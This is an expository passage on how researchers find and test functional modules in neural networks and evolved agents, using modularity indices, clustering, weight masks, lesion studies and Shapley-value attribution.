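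Units can also serve several functions because an agent has several tasks. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, evolved a simulated agent to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines and, in a separate task, to balance a pole. The agent had seven sensory neurons, two motor neurons and two neurons in between. It scored 95.8% on the falling objects and 95.4% on the pole, with no signal indicating which task it was doing. Neither task was solvable with fewer than two in-between neurons, so the agent must have used both neurons for each task.

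During one phase of catching a circle and one phase of balancing the pole, the two neurons' activity, the signals they received and the commands to the motors were almost exactly the same. But the agent was keeping the circle at the edge of its field of view while catching, and the pole near the middle while balancing. Nobody could tell from this stretch of internal activity alone which task the agent was doing. To distinguish the two, Candadai and Izquierdo had to include the agent's body, its surroundings and what it had done just before.

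### Correlation through the environment

An agent's actions affect what it senses next, so two modules can be strongly correlated even if no connection joins them. For example, one module might turn the body towards a smell and another might open the mouth whenever food is straight ahead. Each time the first module finishes a turn, food comes into view and the second becomes active. A Granger causality test would suggest that the first module sends signals to the second. The first does in a sense affect the second, but only through a path that lies entirely outside the network.

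Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, measured the effect of this loop in robots. One robot moved its head to keep a camera pointed at a red ball. In some runs, the researchers replaced its motor commands with previously recorded ones, so the head moved realistically but independently of what the camera saw. With the loop intact, different parts of the image shared more information, especially near the centre of view. The effect was significantly weaker with the recorded commands. The robot's own behaviour had therefore created some of the statistical structure in its sensory data.

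Transfer entropy measures how much one signal's past improves predictions of another, beyond what the other's own past allows. With the recorded commands, transfer entropy between camera and motors mostly disappeared. Some remained from motors to camera, because moving the head still moved the image.

People designed these robots' controllers, and the comparison was mainly between sensors and motors. So the comparison doesn't directly show a false link between two self-organised modules, though the same loop exists in any agent that acts on what it senses.

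### Situations missing from the record

Another of Lungarella and Sporns's results shows how much a record depends on what happened during the recording. The peak transfer entropy from camera to motors was 0.29 bits when the ball jumped to a new position every 5 steps, and 0.05 bits when it jumped every 100 steps. When the ball stayed still in the centre of view, there was no significant transfer, because the robot had no need to move, although it could still have followed the ball.

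A module for escaping from fire would likewise be inactive in a record without fires, so it would look useless. The analysis of the microprocessor had the same weakness, since a chip that is only starting up a game doesn't use everything it needs to play one.

Longer recordings of a trained agent may not help much, because the agent partly chooses its own situations. An agent that has learned to avoid poison from a distance will seldom touch any, so even a very long record may contain few examples of what it does on contact. Mistakes and recoveries also become rarer as the agent gets better at its task.

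### What interventions add

Interventions are the best way to distinguish activity from influence, but making one change at a time may not be enough. Redundancy can hide a unit's role, and Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a neuron whose connection to itself was vital even though removing the whole neuron did no harm. Testing every combination of lesions quickly becomes impractical. A network of 36 units has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, so Fakhar and colleagues tested a sample.

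Interventions can also show that a correlation between modules runs through the environment. In the agent that turns and eats, researchers could hold the sensory input fixed while switching the turning module on and off. If the eating module no longer reacted, the link must have run through the outside world. But fixing the input breaks the loop between agent and environment, and a module may perform its function only while that loop is intact. The two neurons of Candadai and Izquierdo's agent, for example, can't catch or balance anything without a body and an object.

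Researchers can reduce gaps in the record by putting an agent next to poison that it would normally avoid, but they can't try every situation. They can also force activations directly, but this can produce unnatural states. If they set both units in the superposition example to 1, they produce a state that no combination of food, poison and walls would cause. Later units would respond as if there were definitely food and perhaps some poison, which reveals little about the agent's normal behaviour.

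Superposition remains a difficulty. To make the agent register poison, researchers would have to change both units in the right proportion, which would require knowing the pattern beforehand. Even then, adding the poison pattern would lower the totals for food and walls by 0.5 each, because the patterns overlap.

Interventions do not supply the missing design either. Jonas and Kording intervened on every transistor and still had no description of an adder. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests a more promising approach, in which researchers impose states on one small circuit at a time and observe its output. A circuit that adds two binary digits has only four possible inputs, and anyone who tried them all and saw the binary outputs for 0, 1, 1 and 2 would soon recognise addition. But they would first have to know which transistors belonged to the circuit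 and which wires led into and out of it. Engineers can look this up for a processor. Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy of modules. Researchers studying a trained agent also have to find the boundaries between modules themselves, if there are any.

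## How are the boundaries of a module found?

Researchers have to decide which units belong to a module before they can say what it does. Béna and Goodman avoided this problem by building their two subnetworks themselves. In other networks, researchers can look for boundaries by examining the weights, the activations, or how well the network performs a chosen task with some weights removed. These methods can find different modules in the same network.

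### Dividing a network by its weights

Researchers usually analyse the weights by treating the network as a graph, with a point for each unit and a link for each weight that connects two units. The strength of a link is the absolute value of its weight.

Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced the modularity index Q to measure how good a division is:

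Q = Σ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the fraction of all links with both ends in group i, and aᵢ is the fraction of all link ends in group i. The formula subtracts aᵢ² because that is the probability that both ends of a link would fall in group i if links joined units at random.

Suppose units A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one more link joins C to D. Six of the seven links lie inside a triangle, and each triangle has half of the 14 link ends. Dividing the network into the two triangles therefore gives:

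Q = 6/7 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36

Moving C into the other group would reduce Q to about 0.12, and putting all six units in one group would reduce it to 0. When links differ in strength, researchers add up their strengths instead of counting the links.

Six units can be divided into groups in 203 ways and ten units in 115,975, so nobody can try every division of a large network. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, introduced a fast approximate search, now known as the Louvain algorithm:

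1. Put every unit in a group of its own.
2. Take one unit and calculate how Q would change if it moved into the group of each unit it has a link to. Make the move that raises Q most, or leave the unit where it is if no move raises Q.
3. Do the same for the other units, and go through them all again until no single move helps.
4. Turn each group into a single point, add up the links between groups, and return to step 2 with these points. Stop when no move raises Q.

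In the example, A joins B first, because this raises Q by 0.10 and joining C would raise it by only 0.08. C then joins A and B, which raises Q by 0.16, compared with 0.05 for joining D. Eventually each triangle forms a group. The algorithm turns each triangle into a point and then stops, because merging the two points would reduce Q to 0.

The division with the highest Q can still merge groups that are clearly separate. Blondel and colleagues tried the algorithm on a ring of 30 groups. Each group had five units, all linked to each other, and a single link to the next group. The first pass found the 30 groups, but the second merged them into 15 pairs, because this raises Q slightly, from 0.876 to 0.888. Q tends to miss groups that are small compared with the whole network, so the same five units might count as a module in a small agent and as half a module in a large one. *Fast unfolding of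 communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023), a later review of the algorithm, describes versions of Q with an adjustable resolution. These let researchers look for larger or smaller groups, but the researchers then have to justify the resolution they choose.

A high Q doesn't prove that the boundaries are real. Newman and Girvan note that their algorithms always find some division, even in a completely random network. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a network can also have a huge number of very different divisions whose Q is close to the maximum. The maximum depends on the size of the network and the number of modules, so comparing the Q of two agents may reveal little about which is more modular. Layered networks cause further problems, so Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural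 Modules*, adapted the Louvain algorithm before using it on policy networks.

Spectral clustering is another way to search. It gives each unit a number and tries to make the numbers of strongly connected units similar. As von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, this means making the following sum small:

Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all links, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between units i and j, and fᵢ and fⱼ are their numbers. Giving every unit the same number would make the sum zero without dividing anything, so the method also requires the numbers to balance around zero and fixes their overall size. The best numbers are then an eigenvector of a matrix built from the links, called the graph Laplacian. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix changes only by multiplying all of them by the same amount.)

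For the two triangles, a common version of the method gives A and B the number 1, C 0.59, D −0.59, and E and F −1. Separating the positive numbers from the negative ones recovers the triangles. C and D have the numbers closest to zero because each is linked to the other triangle. To find k groups, the algorithm calculates k eigenvectors, which give each unit k coordinates, and then groups units with similar coordinates. Researchers have to choose k, whereas the Louvain algorithm determines the number of groups itself.

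### How clustered trained networks are

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used spectral clustering to divide the units of each trained image classifier into 12 groups. For each group, they divided the strength of the links leaving it by the total strength of its units' links, then added up the results to get the n-cut. A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated. In the two triangles, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's link strength that crosses its boundary, here one seventh.

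A network could have a low n-cut merely because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer at random, clustered the shuffled networks as well, and compared the results. A selection:

| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
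| Digits, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Digits, penalty on the size of weights, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| Digits, convolutional, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| Inception-V3 (photographs) | 2.91 | 2.94 |

Dropout switched off random units during training, and pruning removed 90% of the weights towards the end. The convolutional network applied the same small filters across the whole image. Its units were channels, each containing the output of one filter at every position.

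The ordinary digit networks were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled versions, and each of six well-known networks trained on photographs was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions. The small convolutional networks and the digit networks with the penalty on weights mostly failed this test.

Even when networks were more clustered than their shuffled versions, the difference was modest. In the digit network with dropout and pruning, about 70% of a typical group's link strength crossed its boundary, compared with about 77% after shuffling. Béna and Goodman's subnetworks shared most of their information through far fewer connections than that. The result also depended on the number of groups. Nearly all of Filan and colleagues' 40 pruned digit and clothing classifiers were more clustered than every shuffled version when divided into 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none were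 when divided into two.

Clustering seemed to come from learning. Networks that failed to learn random labels for images of random noise were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. When the set was small enough for networks without dropout to memorise, all ten of those networks became about as clustered as networks trained on real images. Clusters therefore formed on a task without obvious subtasks, as they had in Clune and colleagues' experiment. The task also mattered. Networks that had to add two digits shown side by side were more clustered, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks that saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. One would expect this if the adding networks processed the two digits partly separately.

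### Dividing a network by its activity

Researchers can also record the units' activations while the network runs and group units whose activations rise and fall together. They calculate the correlation between each pair of units, treat it as the strength of a link, and apply the same algorithms as before. They often ignore the sign of the correlation, so two units also count as related if one is active whenever the other is inactive.

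Groups based on correlations in activity can differ from groups based on weights, even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose units 1 and 2 both copy the reading of a smell sensor, and unit 3 adds unit 2's activation to three times the reading of a light sensor. If smell and light vary independently and by equal amounts, units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1, although no weight connects them. Units 2 and 3 are connected, but their correlation is only about 0.32, because light accounts for most of the variation in unit 3's activity. Grouping by correlation therefore puts unit 2 with unit 1, while grouping by the weights between these units puts it with unit 3. If the light stays constant during recording, all three units are perfectly correlated and form one group.

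In layered networks, this kind of disagreement is almost inevitable, because units in the same layer often share inputs but usually have no direct connections. Correlations can also arise through the environment, as in the agent that turned towards a smell and then opened its mouth. In the signal task of Tomoda and colleagues, the wiring was only weakly modular, but an algorithm still used correlations to recover the two predefined groups exactly in the network they illustrate.

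*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) groups the components of a language model by how they respond to changes in the data, rather than by correlation. Biologists use the same reasoning when they look for groups of genes whose activity changes together under different conditions. In both cases, a shared response suggests a shared function but doesn't show what that function is.

### Testing whether the groups do anything

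In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped the neurons of image classifiers into clusters, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

Hod and colleagues tested each cluster's importance by lesioning it and measuring the fall in accuracy. An unusually large number of clusters were more important than the random groups, but the typical cluster was not always. In VGG-16, trained on photographs, lesioning a typical cluster was more harmful than lesioning a random group. In a similar network trained on small images, it was less harmful on average, even though some clusters were unusually important. Clustering was therefore a reasonable way to find candidates for closer study, but many of the clusters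 were not unusually important.

The other test was for coherence, meaning that the units in a cluster respond to related things. For each cluster, an algorithm searched for an image that activated all its units as strongly as possible. The search usually produced stronger activation in a cluster than in a random group of units, which suggests that the units in a cluster detect related visual features. But the clusters hardly ever specialised in a class of object, such as cats or ships. Lesioning a cluster often affected the classes more evenly than lesioning a random group did.

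Across all the networks, Hod and colleagues found no clear difference in quality between clusters from weights and clusters from correlations. The two methods may still have drawn different boundaries, since different groups can have similar scores. In the network trained on small images, correlation clusters were also clearly easier to excite with one image, possibly in part because units that are active together are easier to excite together. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that neither test identifies a cluster's function.

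### Finding the weights that a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, start from a function and search for the module, a set of weights, that performs it. They compare units to wires because one unit may carry a number both to the weights that add it and to the weights that multiply it. Grouping units therefore could not separate the two operations.

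Their method learns a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply.
3. Give every weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9, and repeatedly keep or remove weights at random according to these probabilities.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce errors on the target function, with a penalty that pushes them down unless the weight is needed.
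5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

The mask can't rescale a weight, because that could make the network do something it had not learned.

Csordás and colleagues used these masks to test whether a network has different modules for different functions, and whether it reuses a module when it has to perform the same function twice. For the first test, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, and give the last two digits of the answer. With the addition mask applied, a feedforward network, whose signals pass through the layers in one direction, got every addition right and every multiplication wrong. It tended to add the numbers when asked to multiply them.

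The two modules were partly specialised but still overlapped, so researchers could not remove one operation and leave the other intact. When Csordás and colleagues removed the addition weights, the network got 13% of additions and 69% of multiplications right. When they removed the multiplication weights, it got 20% of additions and 17% of multiplications right. The operations shared many weights in the first and last layers, where they had the same inputs and outputs, and fewer in between. In a recurrent network, removing either set of weights ruined both operations.

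In the second test, a network had to calculate two separate sums, a + b and c + d, with different input and output units for each. The feedforward network learned addition separately for each sum, although one adder could have served for both. Removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. In a recurrent network, the corresponding figures were 2% and 100%. To check that the method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that its middle layers received both sums in the same form. The masks then showed that the two sums shared nearly all the weights in those layers.

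Ordinary networks may learn a second copy of an operation instead of reusing a module because reuse seems harder for them to learn. To reuse a module, a network must bring data from different places into the same form and send each result to the right destination. An agent might similarly learn to avoid predators on its left and on its right with separate weights. Someone who found only one set might call it the avoidance module and be surprised that the agent still avoided predators on the other side after that set was lesioned.

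Networks also failed to reuse weights on a language task, which required translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Csordás and colleagues trained the networks on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask on examples that included "jump" by itself but not in combinations. The masked networks performed poorly on the combinations, so the combinations must have depended on separate weights, even though they follow the same rules as other commands.

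A mask depends on several choices, including the strength of the penalty on the weights it keeps. If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps unnecessary weights, and different functions appear to share more weights than they do. If the penalty is too strong, the mask loses weights that the function needs. Csordás and colleagues raised the penalty until performance on the whole task began to fall, then lowered it slightly. Two masks trained separately for the same function in an image classifier overlapped by about 93%, so the method was quite stable there.

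A mask finds one set of weights that is enough for the function, but the network may contain others. In the task with two sums, Csordás and colleagues removed the middle-layer weights that their mask had selected for one sum and left the first and last layers complete. The networks still got both sums right about 90% of the time. Masks can also create abilities, since other researchers have obtained useful performance just by removing weights from untrained networks. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues applied masks to only some layers. The networks usually worked well, which suggests that the masked layers were still doing their original job. The main exception was a very large network for the two sums.

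### How the boundary affects the function

In the image classifiers, the modules found can depend heavily on the method. Hod and colleagues found almost no clusters specialised in a class of object. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on all classes except one, which removed the weights that only the missing class needed. Accuracy on that class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in a much deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. When the weights needed only for aeroplanes were removed, the network often classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against a blue background.

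These results are compatible, because the weights needed only to recognise aeroplanes may be scattered over many units that also help to recognise other things, in which case no group of units would be an aeroplane module. Hod and colleagues divided the network without deciding beforehand what to look for, so they had no description of what each cluster did. Csordás and colleagues had a description of what each mask did, but only for the functions they had thought to test.

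That is a bigger problem for agents, whose tasks often have no obvious list of subtasks. The classifiers and the arithmetic networks all learned from correct answers. Removing weights from an agent also changes where the agent goes and what it senses, so a mask trained in one set of situations may soon be used in others.

The choice of boundary can change the function that researchers assign, even if they use the same test. Suppose the foraging agent has two identical units that respond to shade, a unit that slows it down, and a unit that opens its mouth when food is within reach. Grouping units by their weights puts the shade units and the slowing unit together. Lesioning this group reduces the pieces of food eaten from twelve to five, as before. Since all the food is in the shade, grouping units by their activity might add the mouth unit. Lesioning this larger group reduces the pieces eaten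 to zero, so the group looks like a module for eating.

A mask for staying in the shade might keep the slowing unit's connection to only one of the shade units, because one is enough. If researchers drew the module's boundary around what the mask kept and treated the other shade unit as a separate module, they could lesion that unit and see no change.

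## What does removing parts of an agent show about their functions?

Once researchers have decided what counts as a part, the most direct test of its function is to remove it and see what the agent can no longer do. Removing one neuron from the simulated foragers that Ruppin described gave an unusually clear result.

### A neuron that switches between two behaviours

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) evolved these agents and analysed them in detail in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*. Poison lay all over the 30-by-30-cell arena, but food lay only in a zone of about 10 by 10 cells in one corner. The score, food eaten minus poison eaten, was divided by the number of pieces of food in the arena, so a perfect agent would score 1.

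Each agent had four sensors covering its own cell and the three cells ahead. These could detect a wall or an item, but not whether the item was food or poison. A fifth, a smell sensor, could distinguish food from poison, but only in the agent's own cell, and it gave random readings when the cell was empty. Some agents also had sensors for their coordinates in the arena, but none could sense which way they were facing. Four motor neurons made the agent move forward, turn left, turn right or eat, and it had to stand still for a step to eat. The neurons between the sensors and motors were all connected to each other and to the motor neurons. Each was either active (1) or silent (0).

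The most successful agents alternated between two behaviours. Outside the food zone they mostly navigated, walking in straight lines and ignoring items to either side. Inside it they foraged, turning to inspect nearby items and staying within a small area. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues forced neurons to stay active or silent and measured how the agent's behaviour changed. In successful agents, a single "command neuron" controlled the switch. These are the averages for two agents over 2,000 lifetimes:

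| Agent | Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turned towards an item beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With position sensors | Normal | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| | Always active | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| | Always silent | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |
| Without position sensors | Normal | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| | Always active | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| | Always silent | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |

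When the neuron was always active, the agent navigated wherever it was. It found the food zone quickly but was slow to return after leaving. When the neuron was always silent, the agent foraged everywhere and took about twice as long to first find the zone.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also mapped the neuron's receptive field, the circumstances in which it was active, by averaging its activity in each cell of the arena over thousands of lifetimes. The neuron was mostly silent in the food zone and active elsewhere. In agents with position sensors, the silent area extended further when the agent was facing out of the zone, so an agent that had just wandered out kept foraging for a while and was more likely to turn back. The map showed only a correlation, but forcing the neuron into each state showed that its activity controlled the behaviour.

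In one simple network, the command neuron acted as a switch by adding a fixed amount to the input of each motor neuron whenever it was active. This changed how the motors responded to the same sensor readings. The ability to tell food from poison relied instead on direct connections from sensors to motors, and it survived every manipulation of the neurons in between.

The textbook chapter *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* explains that command neurons evolved because agents that separated the two behaviours found the food faster, avoided poison better and foraged more efficiently. Lesions of a finished agent support this claim about the neurons' origin only indirectly, by showing that the switch between behaviours is useful now.

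### What a single lesion can establish

If lesioning a part lowers an agent's score, the agent needs that part's normal activity to perform as well as before, at least in the situations tested. But the part may not perform the task that suffered. For example, a lesion that makes a forager walk in circles could reduce how much it eats, even if the lesioned part controls steering rather than feeding.

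A lesion that has no effect is even harder to interpret. In one successful agent without position sensors, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues fixed the in-between neurons at their average activity, one at a time, and only fixing the command neuron changed the score significantly. Yet the other neurons together produced the irregular signals that determined when the command neuron became active again after a silence. The agent depended on them as a group, although it could do without the normal activity of any one of them.

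Redundancy can also make single lesions misleading. Suppose units A and B both detect the smell of food, and unit C moves the agent towards it. The agent can reach food as long as C and at least one of the detectors are intact. Lesioning only A or only B changes nothing, because the other still works, so single lesions suggest that C does everything. Lesioning A and B together would correct the mistake, but if there were three smell detectors, researchers would have to lesion all three. Testing every combination would take many experiments, since a network of 50 neurons has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

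Neuroscientists often look for a double dissociation, in which lesioning one part harms task X but not task Y, and lesioning another harms Y but not X. This is better evidence of specialisation than a single lesion, since it rules out X simply being easier to disrupt. But Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that it still relies on removing one part at a time. It would miss a third part that both tasks use if that part had a backup.

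Some functions may also not be controlled by any single neuron. When the food zone was in the middle of the arena, agents evolved that walked diagonally and still seemed to switch between two behaviours, but Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found no single neuron responsible for the switch.

### What to put in place of the missing activity

Removing a unit from a network means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 in the shade and 12 in the light, and the agent's forward speed is that activation minus 9, so the agent moves at speed 1 in the shade and 3 in the light.

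- **Zero replacement** sets the activation to 0. The speed becomes −9 and the agent shoots backwards, which it never did before. The unit seems to be essential for walking.
- **Mean replacement** sets it to 11, if the agent spends equal time in light and shade. The agent now walks at speed 2 everywhere. It can still walk, but its speed no longer depends on the light.
- **Counterfactual replacement** uses the activation from another situation. If researchers put the value for light, 12, into an agent standing in the shade, it speeds up to 3, as if it were in the light.

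Zero replacement removes both a unit's usual level of activity and the information it carries, so their effects can't be separated. Mean replacement removes the information and keeps the level, but the mean may be a value that the unit never has. The command neuron, for example, is always 0 or 1. If its average were 0.7, fixing it there would give the motors 70% of the usual extra input, an amount that occurs in neither behaviour. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin avoided this problem in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents* by using stochastic lesions, which make a neuron fire at random but as often as it normally does. This keeps the neuron's individual states normal and disrupts only their timing.

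Counterfactual replacement also uses only values that occur in practice, and it tests a more specific claim, that the unit causes the agent to behave differently in light and shade. However, it cannot detect anything that the two situations have in common. If the unit's activation were 12 in both, the replacement would change nothing, even if the agent could not walk without the unit.

Even a normal value can create an abnormal state when combined with the values of other units. If a second unit still registers shade while the first is set to its value for light, later units receive a combination that they may never have received during training. In a network with loops, the disturbance can also grow from step to step. Researchers are then partly measuring how the network reacts to a strange situation that training did not prepare it to handle.

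Lesions are also hard to interpret in agents because they change where the agent goes. The forager whose command neuron was always silent spent far longer looking for the food zone, so it met different items from the intact agent. Its lower score reflects both the immediate change in its actions and the later effects of that change. Researchers can separate the two by putting the intact and lesioned agents in the same situations and comparing only their next actions, although this would miss any function that takes many steps, such as remembering a meal.

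The result also depends on which of a neuron's connections are cut. If its incoming connections are cut, it can still send a constant signal, while cutting its outgoing connections stops its signals from reaching the rest of the network. Motor neurons need particular care because silencing them completely would paralyse the agent and make each one look essential to every task.

### Predicting the effects of several lesions

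Single lesions miss redundancy, and testing every combination is usually impossible. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, proposed a compromise in 2000. Their Performance Prediction Algorithm gives each unit a contribution, chosen so that the contributions predict how well the network performs after any combination of lesions. It minimises the error:

E = (1/2ᴺ) Σ [f(m · c) − pₘ]²

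Here N is the number of units, and the sum runs over all 2ᴺ combinations of intact and lesioned units. For each combination, m is a list with 1 for every intact unit and 0 for every lesioned one, and pₘ is the measured performance as a fraction of the intact network's. The list c contains the units' contributions, so m · c is the total contribution of the intact units. The function f converts this total into a predicted performance and can have any smooth shape that never falls as the total rises.

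Neither c nor f is known at the start, so the algorithm improves them alternately, using the results from a small sample of combinations:

1. Give the units random contributions, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1.
2. Keep the contributions fixed and find the non-decreasing curve f that best fits the measured performance, then smooth it.
3. Keep f fixed and adjust the contributions to reduce the error, in the same way as one would train the weights of a single artificial neuron. Rescale them.
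4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tried this on a network of ten neurons that they built by hand with features that could mislead measures of importance: redundant neurons, feedback from the output, and a pair of neurons that jointly changed how another one responded. Performance was the activity of neuron 10. They compared the algorithm with two other measures of importance. Neuron 9 scored high on the correlation between activity and performance, although it had no effect on the output. Single lesions did not reveal the importance of neurons 4, 5 and 6, because these could stand in for each other. The algorithm avoided both mistakes using 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, and it also detected a weak influence from the feedback. On 230 test combinations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.9978 with the network's actual performance.

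It did about as well on three evolved foragers, with correlations of 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967 over 100 test combinations each. The command neuron had a high contribution in all three. For the motor neurons, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues had lesioned only the signals to the rest of the network, so that the agent could still move. These signals contributed almost nothing in the agent with position sensors but a great deal in the other two, which fitted earlier evidence that those two agents' memory relied on feedback from the motors.

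The contributions also give a measure of how localised a task is:

L = (standard deviation of the contributions) / √((N − 1)/N²)

L is 0 if all the units contribute equally and 1 if one unit does everything. It was 0.56 for the agent with position sensors and 0.35 and 0.47 for the other two, so even in a network with a clear command neuron, one unit was far from doing all the work.

Testing a lesion analysis on new combinations of lesions is a good check, but single-lesion analyses are rarely tested this way. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) describes a later version of the method, called functional contribution analysis, which predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single-lesion results did. Applied to individual connections, it also identified the network's main functional backbone.

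But more than one set of contributions can give accurate predictions. In the example with A, B and C, contributions of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 fit every combination if f rises from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.75. Contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 fit just as well if f rises between 0.8 and 0.9. We could therefore say that C matters twice as much as A or eight times as much.

For some networks, no set of individual contributions can predict the effect of every lesion. Suppose an agent can do a task with A and B together, or with C and D together, but not with any other pair. A works with B but not with C, so B must contribute more than C. But D works with C and not with B, so C must contribute more than B. Ruppin reported this kind of problem in more complex agents, where the contributions of single neurons were not enough to predict the effects of multiple lesions accurately, and the method also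 had to assign contributions to some combinations of neurons.

### Dividing the credit

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise fairly among its members. Applied to a network, it divides the network's performance among its parts. It gives a unique answer for every network and every measure of performance.

As explained earlier, a part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which researchers could restore the parts, starting with every part lesioned:

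γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n parts, S is the set of parts restored before part i, and v(S) is the network's performance with only those parts intact. For the agent that needs C and at least one of A and B, let success count as 1 and failure as 0:

| Order of restoring | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
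| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **2/3** |

A and B each scored zero when lesioned alone. Their Shapley values are positive because A is sometimes restored when C is already present and B is not, and B is sometimes restored when C is already present and A is not.

Averaging over orders follows from four conditions (axioms). The values of all the parts add up to the whole network's advantage in performance over a network with every part lesioned. Interchangeable parts have equal values. A part that never affects performance has a value of zero. If the total score is the sum of the scores on two tasks, each part's value is the sum of its values on the two tasks.

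To see why these conditions are enough, take a task that succeeds only if every member of some group is intact. The members are interchangeable, everyone else is irrelevant, and the values must add up to 1, so each member of a group of k gets 1/k. Any table of lesion results can be written as a combination of such tasks, added and subtracted. If A, B and C stand for 1 when intact and 0 when lesioned, the agent's performance is:

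AC + BC − ABC

The last term prevents success from counting twice when all three are intact. A gets 1/2 from the first term and loses 1/3 in the last, which leaves 1/6. B also gets 1/6. C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3, or 2/3. The four conditions determine every step, so no other division of the credit satisfies them all.

The single lesion still correctly shows that nothing would happen to this agent if only A failed. The Shapley value measures A's share of the credit across every possible state of damage. It also depends on redundancy, since ten identical smell detectors would each have a much smaller value than two would, although the agent would need to smell the food just as much.

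### Shapley values in evolved agents

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced a method for studying networks by removing their parts, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). The basic version tests every combination of lesions, which is feasible for ten neurons (1,024 combinations) but not for the 100 connections among them (about 10³⁰). Keinan and colleagues introduced faster variants in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) and used the method on foraging agents with up to 100 elements.

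The simplest way to save time is to choose some orders at random and average over those. In the example above, A adds 1 in a sixth of all orders and 0 in the rest, so an estimate from 1,000 random orders would typically be wrong by about 0.01. Real agents' scores also vary by chance when nothing changes in the network, so each combination needs many lifetimes or games to distinguish a small contribution from that variation.

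When parts are restored in random order, each is equally likely to return first, last or anywhere in between, so on average half of the other parts are still missing when it returns. Much of the evidence therefore comes from badly damaged networks, in states that the intact agent never enters. The results may not be informative about normal behaviour, even though the four conditions guarantee that they are divided fairly.

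Saggie-Wexler and colleagues applied the basic method to foragers with a harder task. To eat, the agent had to stand still on the food for an exact number of steps, from one to six, so it needed some way of counting. They calculated each neuron's Shapley value and how evenly the values were spread, using 1 − L from the formula above. The longer the agents had to wait, the more evenly the values were spread across their neurons. Only the waiting time in the task had changed, so the additional spread presumably came from counting.

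Work was less spread out in networks whose neurons could build up a voltage over several steps before firing, perhaps because one such neuron could keep part of the count alone. Only a few agents mastered the longest waits, six with these neurons and four with ordinary ones, so the trend is more convincing than any single average. The Shapley values could show which neurons took part in counting, but Saggie-Wexler and colleagues had to study the networks' activity separately to find out how the networks counted.

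### A connection that mattered more than its neuron

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single lesions with Shapley values in an agent that played the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player shoots descending aliens and dodges their fire. They evolved the agent with an algorithm that could add and remove neurons and connections as well as change weights. A separate network compressed each screen into six numbers, and the agent received the numbers for two successive screens, so it could detect which way a shot was moving. It had six output neurons, one for each action. The best agent had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a person. With its weights shuffled, it scored 129.

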